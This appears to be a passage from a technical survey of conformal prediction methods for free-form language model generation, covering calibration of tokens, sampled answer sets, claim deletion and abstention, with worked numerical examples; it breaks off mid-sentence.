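# Conformal prediction for free-form language generation

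## How conformal prediction works and why free text strains it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of candidate answers. The set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. This holds for poor models as well as good ones, though a poor model produces larger sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

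Conformal prediction was developed for problems where the answer is a number or one label from a fixed list. Large language models instead write free text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They produce falsehoods in the same fluent style as facts, and the probabilities they assign don't reliably distinguish the two. A conformal guarantee would therefore be useful, but the original procedure has to be changed to provide one.

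### The threshold rule

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start from an image classifier, a program that gives each class on a fixed list a probability of matching a photograph. The user needs a calibration set, which here means photographs with known classes that played no part in training. The user also picks an error level, written α, which is the share of failures they agree to tolerate. The last ingredient is a nonconformity score, a number that measures how poorly a candidate answer fits the input. A simple choice for images is one minus the probability that the classifier gives the class. The procedure then has three steps:

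1. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new input, go through every possible answer and return all those that score at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. The set might contain one class for a clear photograph and four for a blurred one. With only eight calibration examples, the formula gives the ninth position in a list of eight, so no finite threshold exists and the set has to contain every class.

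### Why the rule gives 90%

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent.

The set contains the right answer for the new input exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. Since the examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among all the scores, assuming no ties. It is at or below the threshold when its rank is between 1 and 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1−α and, without ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Using the 17th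 smallest score as the threshold would have given only 85%.

This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy or the shape of the data, but the usefulness of the sets does. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, but each set would be a random sample of the labels large enough to reach the target coverage.

Coverage is the probability that the set contains a right answer. The proof guarantees *marginal* coverage, which is an average over all inputs and all calibration sets the user might have drawn. This average can be 90% even if coverage is 100% on the easiest 80% of inputs and 50% on the hardest 20%. Guaranteeing coverage within a named group, such as one topic, requires a further step. Coverage from a single small calibration set can also differ noticeably from the average, and the proof does not apply if the inputs in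 use come from a different distribution than the calibration data.

### What open text changes

If we replace the photograph with the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the classifier with a language model, the third step of the rule has to run through infinitely many possible answers. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ strings of exactly ten tokens. Because nobody can enumerate every answer, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) draw samples from the model instead in *Conformal Language Modeling*.

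Sampling limits coverage because no threshold can put a right answer into the set if none of the sampled answers is right. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, shows that coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which the samples include a right answer. If that share is 40%, no choice of score can achieve 90% coverage. In Azizi's tests on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, coverage averaged 65%. Sampling also complicates calibration, which needs the score of a right answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that a calibration question with no right sample has no such score.

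Free text also lets a model word the same answer in many ways. If the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, "Mary Shelley", "It was Mary Shelley" and "Shelley, in 1818" are all correct. The model divides its probability among these and many other wordings, so the probability of any one of them understates its confidence in the fact. Adding up the probabilities of every valid wording would fix this, but *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) treats such a score as intractable.

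Conformal prediction also needs a way to decide which answers are right. A photograph in a calibration set comes with its label, but a generated answer has to be marked right or wrong by a correctness judge, which some papers call an admission function. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. For X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues use a judge that compares the findings in the generated report with those of an expert radiologist. In *Conf-Gen*, Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow a language model to check whether an answer means the same as a reference answer, or a human to mark it where no reference exists. Coverage is then defined by the judge's verdicts. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* objects that loose criteria can pass incomplete or misleading answers. The 90% would still be valid in that case, but some of the answers counted as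 right would be incomplete or misleading.

### Calibrating one token at a time

Unlike the whole answer, the next token comes from a fixed list, so each step of generation is a classification problem. Several early methods applied conformal prediction to these steps.

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested the calibration of nucleus sampling, a standard way of generating text. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some value p, often 0.9, and draws the next token from that group. If the model's probabilities were accurate, a group chosen with p = 0.9 would contain the true next token at least 90% of the time. They checked this at about 246,000 positions in Wikipedia sentences, using OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The models were overconfident, the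 larger ones moderately more so, and the overconfidence was worst where the model looked most certain. To correct this, they sorted the positions into ten bins by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and calibrated a separate threshold for each bin. The correction made little difference to the quality of the text. The calibrated version scored 0.933 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, compared with 0.920 for the ordinary version, but scored 0.003 lower on BERTScore, another quality measure.

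Ravfogel and colleagues concede that words in a sentence are not exchangeable. They argue that words far apart in a text are nearly independent, so the method should lose only some coverage, although the loss is hard to know or bound. They also repeated the calibration with a single token from each sentence, where exchangeability roughly holds, and got similar thresholds.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, choose the calibration data afresh at every step. Their program stores the model's internal state and the nonconformity score at each calibration token. During generation it finds the 100 stored states nearest to the current one and computes the threshold from their scores, giving closer neighbours more weight. The guarantee becomes 1−α minus a penalty, which grows with the difference between the distributions behind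 the calibration points and the new point. Ulmer and colleagues could not compute the penalty. Their weights also depend on the data, which the original proof does not allow. With a 90% target, they obtained these results on a translation model of 400 million parameters and an OPT model of 350 million:

| Method | German–English translation: coverage | Average set, as share of vocabulary | English web text: coverage | Average set, as share of vocabulary |
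|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 92% | 48% | 89% | 5% |
| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.5% | 94% | 99% | 90% |
| Nearest-neighbour variant | 83% | 17% | 94% | 17% |

Conformal nucleus sampling reached high coverage by including nearly the whole vocabulary in its sets. The nearest-neighbour sets were far smaller but missed the coverage target in translation. On web text, uncalibrated nucleus sampling came within one percentage point of 90% coverage with the smallest sets.

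Even a small token set can be hard to interpret. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) found that a standard score on Gemma-2B gave sets of 847 tokens on average. They cut this to 4.3 by removing unused tokens from the vocabulary and sharpening the model's probabilities. A properly recalibrated threshold keeps its coverage under any score, but their coverage fell to 72% at the sharpest setting, so it is doubtful that the small sets carry the guarantee. For the prompt "The atomic number of oxygen is", the set held "8", "eight" and "the". Its size reflected only different ways to phrase the answer, not uncertainty about the number.

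### Why covered tokens do not make a correct answer

Suppose each token set does meet a 99% coverage target. If tokens were independent, coverage for a 100-token sequence would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and reaching 90% would take about 99.9% on each token. Real tokens are not independent, so 99% coverage per token could give sequence coverage anywhere from zero, if every answer contained exactly one failure, to 99%, if all the failures fell in the same 1% of answers.

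These probabilities also describe a model that follows the reference text. Ulmer and colleagues measured coverage by feeding the model the reference text up to each point and checking whether the set contained the next reference token. A model writing freely has no reference text. It draws one token from each set and may draw a wrong one even when the set contains the right one, after which the later sets belong to a different text. Returning every combination would not help, because four tokens at each of 100 steps make about 10⁶⁰ sequences.

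Beam search limits the number of sequences by extending several partial ones in parallel and dropping the weaker ones as it goes. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023) built two conformal versions in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*. In the simpler one, an ordinary beam search proposes a fixed number of sequences and a calibrated threshold selects among them. As with sampling, coverage cannot exceed how often the proposed sequences include a correct one. On a task of predicting the products of chemical reactions, a beam of five contained the right product 64% of the time, so no threshold could raise coverage above 64%.

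The second version lets the size of the beam vary. At the first step, calibration sets a threshold that excludes a fraction α of the correct sequences. Each later threshold is calibrated only on the correct sequences that passed the earlier ones. After L steps, at least (1−α)^L of the correct sequences remain on average, whether or not tokens are independent. For sums of up to five tokens, 99% coverage per step guaranteed 95% overall. Deutschmann and colleagues observed 96%, with about ten sequences in the average final beam. For chemical products of up to 50 tokens, 99.5% coverage per step guaranteed only 78% overall, and the average beam held 47 sequences. Lowering coverage per step to 99% cut the average beam to about four sequences and the guarantee to 60%.

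Both tasks have a single correct output for each input, and Deutschmann and colleagues consider the method less suited to ordinary language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoVeR*, try to avoid the exponential decay by jointly tuning thresholds for clusters of tokens against one failure rate for the whole sequence. Their guarantee reaches 1−α only asymptotically, as the calibration data grow, and it still applies to one reference sequence, so a correct answer with different wording would not count.

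### Calibrating whole answers

The alternative is to treat a prompt and everything the model generated for it as one calibration example. These examples must then be exchangeable with each other. As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out, the tokens in an answer need not be exchangeable, nor even several answers to the same prompt. The judge grades the outputs, and calibration sets how cautious the system must be.

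That caution can take three forms. Quach and colleagues build a set by sampling answers until a calibrated rule indicates that it probably contains an acceptable one. A claim filter instead splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those whose confidence falls below a threshold, though *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* warns that this can leave the answer too vague to be useful. The third form is abstention, where the system returns no answer when its confidence is too low. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use it as the fallback when nothing the model generated will meet the target, whereas an image classifier can fall back on the set of every possible class.

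## What is proved about sets of sampled answers

A system that returns a set of sampled answers needs a rule for when to stop sampling. The rule should make the set likely to contain a right answer without wasting computation or giving the reader a long list. Quach and colleagues calibrate such a rule in their method, conformal language modeling, and much of the later work changes one part of it. Most of the proofs concern the probability that the set contains at least one answer that the correctness judge accepts. They don't identify that answer, and all the others may be wrong.

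### Drawing, rejecting and stopping

The method has three thresholds and a sampling budget, which Quach and colleagues set at 20 draws. It starts from an empty set and repeats four steps:

1. Draw an answer from the language model.
2. Reject the answer if its quality score is too low. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Reject the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set. The measure of similarity is ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they have in common.
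4. Otherwise, add the answer to the set, and stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached the stopping threshold.

If the budget runs out first, the system returns whatever the set contains. The confidence score can be as simple as the number of draws so far, the highest quality score in the set or the sum of the quality scores.

Quach and colleagues illustrate the steps with a chest X-ray. The first two reports from the model describe problems that the X-ray doesn't show, and the third is acceptable. Stopping after two draws would produce a miss, meaning a set with no acceptable answer. A well-chosen quality threshold might remove the two bad reports and leave only the third.

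Rejection can also remove the only right answer. A report of no fluid in the lungs shares most of its words with a report of fluid there, so the third step might discard it as a repeat. The guarantee still holds, because calibration counts misses after rejection.

### A guarantee with two levels

The guarantee has two numbers, ε and δ, in place of the single error level α:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1−ε ) ≥ 1−δ

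The inner probability is over new prompts, with the thresholds already fixed, and the outer one is over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the user has at least a 95% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives thresholds covering at least 80% of future prompts. The guarantee does not limit how low coverage might be when the thresholds miss that 80% target.

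A marginal guarantee of 80% averages over the teams as well as the prompts. It would hold if half the teams had 85% coverage and the other half had 75%, but the two-level guarantee would fail for the teams with 75%. Neither guarantee is conditional, so coverage on a particular topic could still be much lower.

A two-level guarantee implies a weaker marginal one. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) gives the marginal error level as ε + δ − εδ. In the example, coverage is at least 80% with a probability of at least 95%, so average coverage is at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and the marginal error level is 24%.

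Quach and colleagues assume that the prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. This excludes a conversation in which each prompt depends on the previous ones.

### Testing the thresholds

Standard split conformal prediction sorts one score per calibration example and picks one threshold from the sorted scores, so it can't choose three thresholds at once. Quach and colleagues use a more general procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès and colleagues. For each combination of thresholds, called a setting, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the setting misses on more than a fraction ε of prompts. The setting passes if the calibration data reject that hypothesis.

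Take 200 calibration prompts and ε = 0.2. The user runs the sampling procedure with one setting on all 200 prompts, and the judge finds 28 sets with no acceptable answer. That is a miss rate of 14%, but a setting with a true rate above 20% might have been lucky. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the expected number of misses would be 40, and the probability of 28 or fewer would be

P(Binomial(200, 0.2) ≤ 28) ≈ 0.018.

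This is the p-value. Any true rate above 20% would make so few misses even less likely. Since 0.018 is below δ = 0.05, the setting passes. It would still have passed with 30 misses (a p-value of 0.043), but not with 31.

A marginal guarantee is easier to obtain from the same data. For a single threshold, where a more cautious setting never increases misses, it requires (misses + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most α, where n is the number of calibration prompts. With 200 prompts and α = 0.2, this allows up to 39 misses. The two-level guarantee allows only 30 because it must account for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

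Testing more settings also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Ten possible values for each threshold make 1,000 settings, and each bad one has up to a 5% chance of passing. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Even with 20 settings, a setting would need a p-value of at most 0.0025 to pass, which allows at most 24 missed prompts, so the setting with 28 misses would fail.

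Quach and colleagues use a less conservative correction. They use part of the calibration data to find the settings with the best trade-offs between coverage and efficiency, and order these from most to least likely to meet the target. They then test them in that order on the remaining data, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can accept a setting that misses the target only if the first such setting in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

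With probability at least 95%, then, all the settings that passed are valid. The user can pick any of them, even if they use the same data to choose. Quach and colleagues choose the one with the best combination of small sets and few draws after the first right answer. If no setting passes, the procedure returns null and offers no set.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

It might seem simpler to calculate the number of draws directly. Quach and colleagues give a toy version in which each draw is right with the same known probability p, independently of the others. After k draws, the chance of having no right answer is (1−p)^k, so the smallest number of draws that keeps it at or below ε is

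k = ⌈log ε / log(1−p)⌉.

They call this unrealistic, since nobody knows p for a new prompt. Using the average success rate instead doesn't work. Suppose that p is 0.8 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half. The average is 0.45, and for a target of 10% misses the formula gives four draws. The actual miss rate with four draws is about 33%:

| Draws per prompt | Misses on easy prompts (p = 0.8) | Misses on hard prompts (p = 0.1) | Misses overall |
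|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 66% | 33% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 12% | 6% |

After four draws, the easy prompts have almost no misses left to remove, so they can't offset the misses on hard prompts. Because (1−p)^k is convex in p, the average miss rate over a mix of prompts is always higher than the formula's value at the average p.

Calibration avoids this mistake because it counts misses over the actual mix of prompts. With enough data, it would show that a fixed number of draws must be at least 16. Sixteen draws still miss on 19% of the hard prompts, and they are also used on easy prompts, where two would have kept misses to 4%. A confidence score that depends on the sampled answers can do better by letting sampling stop sooner on easy prompts.

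### When sampling never finds a right answer

Drawing more answers eventually produces a right one for a prompt with p = 0.1, but never for a prompt with p = 0. Prompts with p = 0 therefore set a minimum miss rate, and a limit on the number of draws raises that minimum. With at most 20 draws, 12% of the hard prompts in the table get no right answer, so the overall miss rate can't fall below 6%.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured such a floor for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the model found a right answer within 25 draws about 85% of the time, which puts the floor at about 15%. The method of Quach and colleagues returned null on every trial until ε reached 0.2, and it needed ε = 0.25 to find a valid setting every time. Shahrokhi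 and colleagues attribute the gap to the rejection rules, which sometimes discard a right answer.

Returning null is honest but crude. Depending on the calibration data, the method either returns a set for every prompt or declines the whole task, even if the model would have answered most of the prompts correctly.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes a valid set possible at any error level by adding a label called "everything else", which stands for every answer the model has not yet produced. A set with this label always covers the right answer but gives the reader little information, so the aim is to include the label as rarely as possible.

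To decide when the label is necessary, they estimate the missing mass, the probability that the right answer is not among those sampled. The classical Good–Turing estimate is N₁/t, where t is the number of draws and N₁ is the number of answers that occurred exactly once. Suppose ten draws for "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?", grouped by meaning, give Mary Shelley six times, Percy Shelley twice, and Lord Byron and Bram Stoker once each. Two answers occurred once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

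Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass. Their estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of distinct answers that occurred exactly twice. In the example this is 2/100, or two percentage points. Their system keeps sampling answers to a prompt until the estimated gain falls below a cutoff, which is set to keep the average number of draws within a budget. Because the estimate depends on repeats, it is zero after ten different answers, even though the estimated missing mass is 100%.

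The final step is ordinary conformal prediction with one threshold. A sampled answer has a nonconformity score of one minus its estimated probability, which lies between 0 and 1. The "everything else" label has a score of two minus the estimated missing mass, which lies between 1 and 2, so a set includes the label only if it also includes all the sampled answers. If the calibrated threshold were 1.7, the label would appear wherever the estimated missing mass was at least 30%. The *Frankenstein* set would not include the label, because the label's score there is 1.8.

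A calibration prompt with no correct sample is no longer a problem, because the label's score replaces the missing score. The resulting guarantee is marginal and requires only exchangeability. Poor estimates make the sets less informative but not invalid.

The estimates are likely to be poor when a model is consistently wrong. Noorani and colleagues prove that their scores and sampling rule are optimal if the model draws answers from the true distribution. But a real model may give the same wrong answer ten times. No answer then occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero and the label gets the worst possible score, 2. If this happens on more than roughly a fraction α of the calibration prompts, the threshold rises to 2 and every set includes "everything else".

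A third response is to work out beforehand which error levels are possible. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* draws a fixed number of answers for each of n calibration prompts and counts the prompts with no right answer among them. Dividing this count by n + 1 gives the paper's "minimum risk level". If 24 of 200 prompts have no right answer, the minimum is 24/201, or 11.9%. The guarantee applies only to error levels above the minimum, and below it the observed coverage typically fell short of the target. Drawing more answers per prompt lowers the minimum, with diminishing returns.

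The calibration rule in the same paper is slightly stricter than the stated minimum. It requires an error level of at least (24 + 1)/201, or 12.4%, so no threshold would qualify at 12%. The paper describes its procedure as learn-then-test, but the guarantee it proves is marginal. The proof also assumes that α is fixed in advance, so it doesn't strictly apply if a user looks at the minimum first, picks an α just above it, and then calibrates on the same data.

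### Predicting the number of draws

Generative Prediction Sets, a method by Shahrokhi and colleagues, declines individual prompts instead of the whole task. It predicts how many answers a prompt will need before sampling any, and calibration then corrects the predictions.

For each calibration prompt, they sample up to M answers (25 in their experiments) and record the position K of the first right one, or set K to M + 1 if none is right. A small predictor, trained on separate data, estimates the success probability p from the prompt alone, using either the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt or the model's internal state after processing it. The toy formula then converts each prompt's p into a number of draws, instead of using one average p for all prompts.

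The nonconformity score is the shortfall, meaning how far K exceeds the predicted number of draws, or zero if it doesn't. The method adds the conformal threshold for these shortfalls to every prediction as a correction. With α = 0.1, the prediction is two draws for a prompt with an estimated p of 0.8 and 22 draws for a prompt with an estimated p of 0.1. If the correction is three, the method takes five draws for the first prompt and 25 for the second. If it is four, the method takes six draws for the first and abstains on the second, because 26 draws would exceed the budget.

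The marginal guarantee holds even with a bad predictor, but the correction is larger and the method abstains more often. If the predictor makes the same prediction for every prompt and the model fails on too many prompts, the method abstains on all of them.

Abstention counts as coverage here because it formally means returning every possible answer, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the abstention rate. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks, the method covered 96% of prompts with GPT-4o-mini at a 10% error level, but it abstained on 84% of them.

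To compare their method fairly with that of Quach and colleagues, Shahrokhi and colleagues had to convert a marginal guarantee into a two-level one. The coverage of an ordinary conformal threshold varies across calibration sets according to a known beta distribution, so a low enough marginal error level gives a two-level guarantee. With 330 grade-school maths problems for calibration, they used a marginal error level of 6.6% to match ε = 10% and δ = 5%.

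### Filtering in stages

SCOPE-Gen, a method by Kladny and colleagues, keeps the three thresholds but calibrates them one after another, so ordinary conformal prediction works at each stage. It first draws answers until a running score passes a threshold. In one version, this score is the sum of the answers' quality scores plus a term that grows with the number of draws.

Two filters then shrink the set. The diversity filter starts with a randomly chosen answer and repeatedly adds the answer that differs most from those it has kept, until all the others are too similar to them. The quality filter goes through the answers kept by the diversity filter from best to worst and stops when quality falls below its threshold.

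The final set contains a right answer only if the draws produced one and both filters kept at least one. The overall coverage is therefore a product:

P(draws contain a right answer) × P(diversity filter keeps one, given that the draws contain one) × P(quality filter keeps one, given that the diversity filter kept one)

If the factors are equal, each must be about 96.5% to give 90% overall. Each stage uses its own part of the calibration set, and the filters are calibrated only on prompts where a right answer survived the previous stage. The resulting guarantee is marginal.

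The main benefit of SCOPE-Gen is less work for the judge. The method of Quach and colleagues requires a verdict on each distinct answer within the budget, whereas with SCOPE-Gen the judge can stop at the first right answer to a prompt. For X-ray reports, this meant about four checks per prompt instead of 20.

Like the other methods, SCOPE-Gen is limited by how often sampling produces a right answer. A calibration prompt with no right answer within the sampling limit has an infinite score. With 19 prompts and a 10% error level for the first stage, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, so it is infinite if two or more prompts have infinite scores. SCOPE-Gen then rejects the calibration, which amounts to returning null.

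### A more general theorem

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues) proves a theorem that applies to many kinds of output besides sets of answers. The theorem requires a rule that selects an output from the model's generations and becomes more cautious as a single parameter λ increases, along with verdicts on the outputs selected for the calibration prompts. Calibration picks the smallest λ at which the average verdict is at least (n + 1)/n times the target. With 200 prompts and a target of 80%, at least 161 outputs must be acceptable, which allows at most 39 misses, as in the marginal example above.

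The verdict can be a number instead of a yes or no. In one application, ten people judged whether a generated image was a copy of a training image, and the verdict was the share who said it was not a copy. The guarantee is then a lower limit on the expected share. For sets of answers, the guarantee is the usual marginal one.

Their version for question answering has only one threshold, λ. It draws answers until the best quality score exceeds λ, then removes duplicates, keeping one copy of each answer so that no correct answer is lost. In their tests, this gave smaller sets than the method of Quach and colleagues at most coverage levels. They argue that both that method and SCOPE-Gen make sets unnecessarily large by calibrating each threshold on a separate part of the data. SCOPE-Gen does split the data this way, but Quach and colleagues test all three thresholds together.

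The theorem also limits how far the average can exceed the target. For yes-or-no verdicts, the excess is at most 1/(n + 1) plus the expected size of a jump in the average verdict near the chosen λ. The jump can be large when λ is a number of draws. In the earlier mix of easy and hard prompts, going from one draw to two cuts the miss rate from 55% to about 43%, and no setting gives a rate in between.

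In *Conf-Gen*, abstention counts as meeting the target. In the basic form of the method, the system abstains only at the most cautious setting. If no other setting passes, it therefore abstains on every prompt, much as it would with null.

The main theoretical advance concerns what happens as λ increases. Earlier theory, known as conformal risk control, required that raising λ never make the verdict worse on any prompt. Sets that only grow as λ increases meet this requirement, since adding an answer can't remove a right one. A system that returns a single answer may not meet it, for example if it queries a series of increasingly capable models and returns the first answer whose confidence score exceeds λ. Raising λ could then replace a right answer from a small model with a wrong one from a larger model.

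*Conf-Gen* allows such reversals on individual prompts, provided that more caution doesn't lower the expected verdict, even after accounting for which λ the calibration selected. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that this condition is harder to verify formally. The condition follows from the construction for growing sets, but for the series of models it depends on the larger models being better on average for the prompts in question.

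## What is proved about deleting claims and declining to answer

A reader who receives a set of sampled answers still has to work out which is right. Claim filters and abstention avoid this by returning at most one text. Both rely on the fact that an empty output can't be wrong, which makes the proofs short but limits what the guarantees mean.

### An answer as a set of statements

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to treat a single text as a prediction set. Their idea uses entailment: one statement entails another if it can't be true without the other being true as well. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", which in turn entails "Lincoln was born in the United States". The entailment set of an answer y consists of all the statements that entail it:

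E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

The entailment set of "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born in X" for every town X in the state. The set for "Lincoln was born in the United States" includes all of those statements and others, such as "Lincoln was born in Chicago". Making an answer less specific therefore enlarges its set.

An answer counts as correct if a trusted reference entails it, meaning that the reference belongs to the answer's entailment set (the statements that entail the answer). A procedure that guarantees the set will contain the reference 90% of the time therefore also guarantees that 90% of answers are correct. The procedure doesn't have to list the infinitely many statements in the set, because the answer represents them all. The reference can be one sentence or all the Wikipedia pages on a subject, and the proof works with any judge of entailment.

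### Split, score, delete and merge

Mohri and Hashimoto make answers less specific by deleting claims:

1. Split the model's answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. Delete the claims that do not score above a threshold.
4. Merge the remaining claims into a text.

GPT-4 does the splitting and merging in the implementation. One of the claim scores counts how many of five additional answers to the same prompt contain the claim. A higher claim score means more trust, the opposite of a nonconformity score.

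Calibration needs one number for each answer. This is the safe threshold, the lowest threshold at which no false claim survives, provided that none survives at any higher threshold either:

r = inf{t : for every t′ ≥ t, the reference entails the text left at t′}

Suppose a calibration answer about *Frankenstein* contains five claims, which the correctness judge has marked:

| Claim | Score | Verdict |
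|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | 0.98 | True |
| It first appeared in 1818 | 0.93 | True |
| Shelley was born in London | 0.85 | True |
| Lord Byron wrote the preface | 0.70 | False |
| Shelley began the novel near Lake Geneva | 0.60 | True |

The safe threshold is 0.70, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. At that threshold the filter deletes the claim about Byron but also the true claim about Lake Geneva. Five more errors scoring below 0.70 would not change the threshold, but a single error scoring 0.95 would raise it to 0.95, leaving only the claim about who wrote the book. How much the filter deletes therefore depends on the score of the most confident error rather than the number of errors. An answer with no false claims has a safe threshold of zero.

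The safe threshold serves as the nonconformity score of the whole answer, and the rest is ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the position is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so the overall threshold is the 16th smallest safe threshold. Suppose that six of the 19 answers have no false claims and that the other safe thresholds are

0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.76, 0.83, **0.88**, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99.

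The overall threshold is 0.88. A new answer with the same claims and scores as the one in the table would keep only its first two claims. A threshold of 0.70 would have been enough to make it correct, but the system has no verdicts on new answers and must apply the same threshold to all of them. The threshold would be 0.96 with α = 0.1, which would keep only the claim about who wrote the book, and 0.99 with α = 0.05, which would delete every claim.

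### Why the deletion rule works

The new answer also has a safe threshold, but its value is unknown. By the usual rank argument, it is at or below the 16th smallest calibration value with probability at least 80%. Whenever it is, the overall threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer. In general, the output contains no false claims with probability at least 1−α. If the filter only deletes claims, the usual upper limit on this probability also holds.

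The definition of a safe threshold has to cover every higher threshold because the overall threshold will usually be higher than the one the new answer needs. Deletion always meets this condition, since a stricter filter never restores a deleted claim. The definition also lets the proof cover other edits, such as rewriting, where a more cautious version might contain a new error.

The proof also requires the strictest setting to delete every claim, so that every calibration answer has a safe threshold. In most methods that use sampled sets, by contrast, a calibration prompt with no correct sample has no finite score. A claim filter can therefore meet any error level down to 1/(n+1), even with a model that is usually wrong, though the output may be very short. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, the filter kept about half of the claims in biographies at an 80% target.

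The guarantee for the merged text assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim. This may not hold, because a language model does the merging. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that readers can check. The same assumption also reduces the judge's work, because the judge can give one verdict per claim instead of one for every possible shortened version of the answer.

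They also prove a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the surviving claims is true. Suppose the share is 80%. The unedited *Frankenstein* answer meets this requirement, since four of its five claims are true. But the filter first deletes the lowest-scoring claim, the true one about Lake Geneva, leaving only three true claims out of four. The safe threshold is therefore still 0.70. The threshold would drop to zero if the required share were 75%.

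Quach and colleagues had already proved a related result in 2023, as an addition to their sampled sets. Their component selection splits all the answers in a set into sentences and keeps those whose confidence reaches a threshold, so the output may combine sentences from different answers. Its two-level guarantee is that the selection contains no incorrect sentence for at least a fraction 1−α of future prompts. They calibrate on all 20 draws for each prompt, the maximum for a set, so the guarantee holds whichever rule stops the sampling. Mohri and Hashimoto added the link to entailment and a simpler calibration by ranks, and their method outputs an edited version of a single answer.

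### Empty answers count as successes

An empty output contains no false claims, so it satisfies the factuality requirement. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say it does so "vacuously" and warn that a strict threshold can reach its target by removing nearly all content.

Suppose 90% of outputs pass and 40% are empty. The 10% that fail must all be among the 60% that are not empty, so one in six non-empty answers contains an error. More generally, if a share e of outputs is empty, the error rate among the rest can be as high as α/(1−e). If 90% of outputs were empty, every remaining answer could contain an error and the filter would still meet a 90% target.

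*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports such a gap for a system that looks up documents before answering. In a test using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and questions from real Google searches, with a 95% target, only 17% of the filtered answers were non-empty. Of these, 89% were fully supported. The filter still met its target because the 83% of outputs that were empty counted as successes.

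### Errors among the answers given

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that samples several answers to a prompt and asks the language model which of them agree. The system returns the answer that agrees with the most others if the number of matches reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

A prompt counts as a failure only if the system answers it and is wrong. Raising the threshold can't add failures, so they choose the lowest threshold at which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. The resulting marginal guarantee is

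P(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α.

If the system answers half of all prompts, up to one in five of its answers may be wrong. Calibration counts mistakes that the model makes every time, but no threshold on agreement among its answers can separate them from right answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, limit a different probability:

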